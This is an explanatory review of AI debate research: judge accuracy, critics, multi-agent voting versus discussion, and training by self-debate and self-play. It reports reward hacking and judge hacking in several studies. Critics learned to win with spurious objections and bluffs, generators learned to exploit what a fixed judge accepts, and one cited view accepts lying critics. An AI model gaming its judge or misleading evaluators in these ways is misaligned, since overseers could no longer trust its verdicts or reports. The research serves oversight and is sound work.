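Carro and colleagues also told some judges to start with a false belief. Debate didn't make Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate with or without this instruction. With it, Claude was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. However, the instructions asked the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may just have been staying in character.

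The commercial models probably knew most of the facts already, whereas the human readers didn't. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. This fits the earlier experiments in which the story was hidden from the judge. If the suggestion is right, the gains from debate are weaker evidence that it improves judgment itself.

When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, they tended to follow the majority, right or wrong. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite tendency.

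### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when debate helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution. In their version of consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution, so the comparison wasn't weakened by making it defend answers it thought were wrong.

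Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The 7-point gain comes from repeating one comparison with simpler instructions, which halved the original gain of 14 points. Most of the benefit came from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

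In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Each judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's own score but did not exceed it.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when it had a critic. Without one, the smaller gpt-oss model had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With one, that fell to between 16% and 31%. Many people also check less when a confident expert joins the conversation.

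In the programming tests, a second adviser without a critic's role didn't match the gain from a critic, so the gain didn't come just from using more computing power. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with rebuttals as without them 94% to 99% of the time. In the theory, though, most of the benefit comes from successive rounds narrowing the dispute. Here the first objection was apparently specific enough for the judge to check, so these experiments provide little evidence about problems that need a long debate.

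### Arguing for what the model believes

In theory, the debater with the true answer should have an advantage, but a debater may sincerely believe a wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue better for positions they believe. They used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and counted an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated or reworded the question.

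The four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, which fits Mill's preference for opponents who mean what they say. But when the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that would suit the judge's supposed personality instead of the one they believed. When one model spoke after the other, the second speaker had a significant advantage, which a fair test has to cancel out.

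Oddly, the models' arguments *against* their own beliefs were rated higher for quality, especially for clarity and relevance. Different AI models judged the debates and rated the arguments, so they may have applied different standards. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether a debater's sincerity would lead a judge to the truth.

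## Training language models by debate

In most of the AI debates described so far, the models did not learn from winning or losing. Developers can train them to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the behavior that received the highest rewards.

What a model learns depends on how it is rewarded. A verifiable reward goes only to answers that match a known correct one, so a model can't earn it just by being persuasive. Maths problems have known answers, but most of the questions people argue about don't. The alternative is to reward whatever a judge votes for. A judge can give a verdict on any question but makes mistakes, and exploiting them may be easier for a model than doing the task well. Exploiting a judge's mistakes is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking.

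### Discussion or a simple vote

In multi-agent debate, several AI models, often copies of the same one, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and can revise its own. After one or more rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Despite the name, no model has to defend a side, so the closest human comparison is the genetics students who discussed a question with their neighbours before answering it again.

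In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much the discussion contributes. They gave seven question sets to groups of five copies of a small model. Some groups discussed their answers in one of three formats, while others just voted on their first answers.

| Model | One copy | Best discussion format | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
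| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Nearly all of voting's lead with Qwen came from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and the best discussion format only 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. With Llama, voting stayed ahead even without arithmetic. Longer discussions didn't help. When every Qwen copy could read all the others' answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% with two rounds to 70.5% with five.

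Choi and colleagues explain this mathematically by treating a model's belief as a tally of evidence. Suppose one copy of a model starts with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees answers from five other copies that are also right 60% of the time, and adds a point for each. On average, the right answer gains three points and the wrong one gains two, so the tally becomes nine to six, which is still 60%. A particular group may drift towards the truth or away from it, but average accuracy stays the same however long the copies talk. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A vote does better because independent errors tend to cancel out. If five independent copies are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

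A weak model does gain from stronger partners under these assumptions. If its five partners were right 80% of the time, its average tally would become ten to five, or 67%. But if the partners also update on the weak model's answers, they become less accurate. Choi and colleagues prove that, for mixed groups of this kind, their measure of the group's collective accuracy still doesn't change on average.

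The explanation assumes that the copies count each other's answers without checking the reasoning behind them. To measure how much accuracy the groups lost when copies gave up right answers, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any copy that reached the right answer had to keep it. This version was 82.9% accurate after five rounds, but it can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the answer. A practical substitute, which nudged copies towards the majority's answer, reached 76.3% at best, slightly below a plain vote.

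### Learning from two conflicting solutions

If models gain little from discussion because they can't tell good reasoning from bad, training might help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, developed a method for this called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). It works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a maths problem with a known answer. The software discards problems on which all eight are right or all eight are wrong.
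2. The software picks two of the solutions. In the more successful version of the method, one gives the model's most common answer and the other its second most common, in random order.
3. The model reads both solutions and writes four or eight new ones.
4. Every solution from either round earns +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.
5. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that earned more than the average for the same prompt.

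Suppose the correct answer is 15, but five of the first eight solutions give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. The model is then given one solution for 12 and one for 15, and gets the reward only if its final answer is 15. The prompt doesn't show which answer was more common, so the model has to look for the mistake.

Liu and colleagues compared SDRL with ordinary reinforcement learning, which stops after the first round. The figures below are averages over four sets of maths problems, some from competitions.

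| Model | Training | One answer | Vote of five copies | Vote after one round of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SDRL | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | SDRL | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SDRL | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

For the largest model, discussion lowered accuracy by 0.6 points after ordinary training but raised it by 4.9 points after SDRL. The models also became 1.3 to 3.6 points more accurate when answering alone, so practice at comparing conflicting solutions seems to have improved their individual reasoning.

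The improvement may have simpler causes too. SDRL makes the model write up to twice as many solutions per problem, so some of the gain could come from extra practice. Two of the four problem sets come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, and have only 30 problems each. The largest model's 11-point gain after discussion on the 2024 AIME problems amounts to about three more correct answers.

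Liu and colleagues also extended the tally model to explain why the benefit of discussion runs out. They let a copy add points for its own assessment of the reasoning it has read. In the earlier example, suppose it adds five such points and four of them go to the right answer on average. Its tally becomes 13 to 7, or 65%. If its assessments are just as useful in the next round, the share rises only to about 68%, because the new points are added to a larger total.

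Meanwhile, the copies' answers become more alike, so voting helps less. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, five copies whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. In the experiments, accuracy usually rose in the first rounds and then fell.

### A critic that learns alongside the model

Unlike SDRL, which asks a model to compare solutions, *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to find faults in the first one's solutions. The first model, the reasoner, writes a solution, and the second, the discriminator, divides it into short pieces and marks each one as sound or unsound. The reasoner earns 1 for a correct final answer, plus the share of pieces marked sound. If eight of ten pieces are marked sound, a solution earns 1.8 with a correct final answer and 0.8 with a wrong one, so the reasoner still gets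 some credit for the sound pieces of a failed solution.

The discriminator learns alongside the reasoner. It is rewarded for distinguishing the reasoner's solutions from reference solutions, and for giving marks that agree with whether the final answer was right. Unlike a debater, it is not rewarded for persuading anyone that a correct solution is wrong.

On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for a Qwen model and from 43.7% to 53.7% for a Llama model. These figures compare each model before and after the training, so they include any gains it would have made from ordinary training. The Qwen reasoner was almost five times as large as its discriminator, which suggests that a critic can be useful without being better at math than the model it critiques. But the discriminator was first trained on examples graded by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

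### Self-play against a stronger opponent

None of these methods tests whether a stronger opponent is better for learning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came closer by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Kuhn poker, in which two players bet on who holds the higher card from a deck of three. The rules determine the winner, so there is no judge to persuade.

In the first version of the study, the researchers trained the model separately against four opponents: itself, a program that chose valid moves at random, an intermediate model (Mistral-Small-3), and a strong one (Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite). The last three opponents never changed. The researchers then tested the model on maths and general reasoning problems unrelated to poker.

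Training by self-play gave the best results, about 40% on maths and 45% on general reasoning. Gemini was the best fixed opponent, but the model trained against it scored 5 points lower on maths and 3 on general reasoning. The win rates may partly explain this gap.

| Training step | Wins against Gemini | Wins in self-play, against the model from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
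| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

A model that loses every game gives the training algorithm nothing to work with. The algorithm scores each result by subtracting a running average of past results:

score = result − average

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each game is scored by subtracting the model's average result. If the model wins half its games, the average is 0, so wins score 1 and losses −1, and the algorithm can favour the moves that led to wins. If the model always loses, the average falls to −1, so each further loss scores −1 − (−1) = 0, which gives the algorithm no basis for favouring one way of losing over another. The Elo calculation showed a similar problem with judging one's progress against far stronger opponents.

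Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves at the same rate as the model. It also avoids the opposite problem, where the model becomes too strong for an opponent that doesn't improve. By the end of training against Gemini, the model was winning most games, and Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit Gemini's fixed habits instead of playing better in general.

The weakest opponent, the random program, was the worst for learning because it never made an invalid move, not because it was easy to beat. An invalid move lost the game, and the untrained model made them often. To beat the random program, the model had to get through a whole game without one, and it never learned to. Mistral and Gemini sometimes made invalid moves themselves, which gave the model some early wins to learn from.

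This is some evidence for choosing an equal opponent over a much stronger one. But Gemini was stronger only at the start, and it didn't adapt as the self-play opponent did, so the difference in results may not be due to strength alone. A fairer test of the usual advice would use an opponent that kept improving and stayed slightly ahead. Training against Gemini also seems to have helped, since the untrained model had averaged only about 31% on maths. And a poker opponent never explains why a move was bad, while an economist arguing about tariffs could explain what was wrong with an argument.

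It is also unclear how much the model's reasoning improved. When the researchers retested the untrained model for a later version of the study, its score on one set of maths problems was 73.4% instead of 65.8%. That reduced the gain from training on poker from 10.6 points to 3.0 on this set, although the average gain over eight sets remained about 9 points. Training on three games added only 2 points for a Llama model already trained to follow instructions. The larger gains for models with less of this training may partly come from learning to set out an answer properly.

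### Early training with a judge's vote

Early attempts to train debaters on a judge's votes didn't make the judges significantly more accurate.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. As in the experiments with untrained models, the debates were about stories that the judge couldn't read. A small Llama model debated a copy of itself, with one copy defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The model got no separate reward for being right, so training made it more likely to give speeches that the judge found convincing, whichever side it was on.

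The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was 4 percentage points more accurate when it judged debates between trained debaters, a small but highly significant improvement. Training consultants produced no such trend. Arnesen and colleagues had adjusted the judge beforehand because the original GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though half the consultants were defending wrong answers.

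They then showed the judge speeches by two consultants, one for each answer, who hadn't seen each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so debate's advantage here came more from letting the judge hear both sides than from the debaters' replies to each other. Unlike with debaters, though, the judge didn't become more accurate as these consultants became more persuasive.

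### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

These debaters had to defend answers the researchers assigned. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team let the model choose its own answer and tested whether training made that answer more accurate. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

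One model acts as both generator and critic. The generator writes a solution to a competition maths problem, and the critic writes a critique of it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the generator's final answer is correct, voting eight times on each debate. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, the generator's reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, before any penalties for breaking the rules on format or length.

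The judge did not change during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the debating model could at the start, but the debating model soon overtook it. During debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained two other generators, one with the same judge but no critic and one with verifiable rewards.

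| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with critic | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% |

Training with verifiable rewards gives an approximate ceiling, since no judge could do better than knowing the answer. It scored 77.3, which is 4.7 points above the 72.6 from training without a critic. Adding the critic raised the score to 74.7, a gain of 2.1 points. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered 45% of the gap (2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45).

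That percentage is less certain than the 2-point gain it comes from, because the team trained only one model with verifiable rewards. If that model's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of the team's margin of error, the 2-point gain would be about two-thirds of the gap. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate had a higher peak than the other judged method, but acknowledges that this figure is too confident because they calculated it as if several attempts at the same problem were independent.

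### Keeping the accuracy

Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that debate kept accuracy from falling as training continued. The generator's accuracy levelled off near its peak with a critic, but without one it peaked and then fell, even though its reward kept rising. Developers who know the correct answers can stop training at the peak, but those who need a judge because nobody knows the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

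A model's reward can rise without its accuracy improving. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Later, the model has learned what the judge tends to accept. It still gets 70 of 100 right, but the judge now accepts 69 of those and 25 of the wrong ones, so the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94. The team tracked this problem with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example, the coefficient falls from 0.63 to 0.29. In the real experiment, it fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

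The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator then hacked the judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped further. When the generator could reply, training with the weakened judge made it nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic and the normal judge. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, much as Elasky and colleagues found with untrained models.

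As in the poker experiment, the opponent seems to work best if it learns too. When Kenton and colleagues tried critics that didn't change during training, the generator did no better than without a critic. This result was preliminary, and other work they cite suggests the opposite. In that work, researchers imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic more persuasive this way added little.

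### What the critics learned

The critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker", put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, but its reward went up only when the judge rejected the solution. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. A second critic, instructed to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution, ended up behaving the same way. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make competitive debate more honest by asking debaters to care about the truth, though a language model may respond to rewards more single-mindedly than a student does.

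When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first. But the judge and critic kept those answers from being rewarded, and the generator eventually became about as accurate as usual.

Critics learned to point out real gaps in the solutions, but also to exploit the judge's weaknesses with trivial or unfounded objections. In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator must write a solution that survives any attack.

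The researchers solved this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run, and penalising critics that went over. All the successful results with critics depend on a limit like this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake to a judge that is worse at maths, so the limit may lead the judge to accept a flawed solution. A limit that suits one judge may also be too generous for another. Critics often bluffed the weakened judge successfully even within the limit.

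Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not especially worried about dishonest critics, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, the critic may even lie, as long as the generator ends up giving correct answers. However, they admit that the hacking doesn't inspire confidence.

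But the generator and critic are the same model with different instructions, so the training that improved its answers also taught it to mislead a judge. The team has left broader effects on deception to future work. The ability to mislead may not matter to someone who wants to use the model to solve maths problems, but a student who got better at both solving problems and defending bad objections would do both in later arguments.

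Kenton and colleagues also tested the ability to find mistakes separately from the ability to convince a weaker judge of them. In one experiment, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. In another, they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

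### When accuracy rises and judging gets worse

Training by debate doesn't always protect the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on the prover–estimator game, which theorists designed to handle obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the DeepMind one, with a generator, a critic and a weaker AI that judged maths solutions. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse.

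A generator can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to mislead it, the judge accepts only 40% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but they still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favors solving the problem correctly. That incentive disappears only if the critic becomes so effective that the judge accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

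Kenton and colleagues think the main difference was the difficulty of the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of theirs, and the judging was nearly as good as it could get, so they had to limit the length of the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems, so its model could still improve a lot at both solving them and criticising solutions. Presumably a critic that is already good at finding real mistakes can increase its reward mainly by inventing false ones.

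This is plausible, but the limit on critiques could explain the difference just as well. The DeepMind critics also came to dominate the debates when their critiques had no length limit, even though the problems were hard. Training the same model on easy and hard problems, with and without the limit, would help separate the two explanations.
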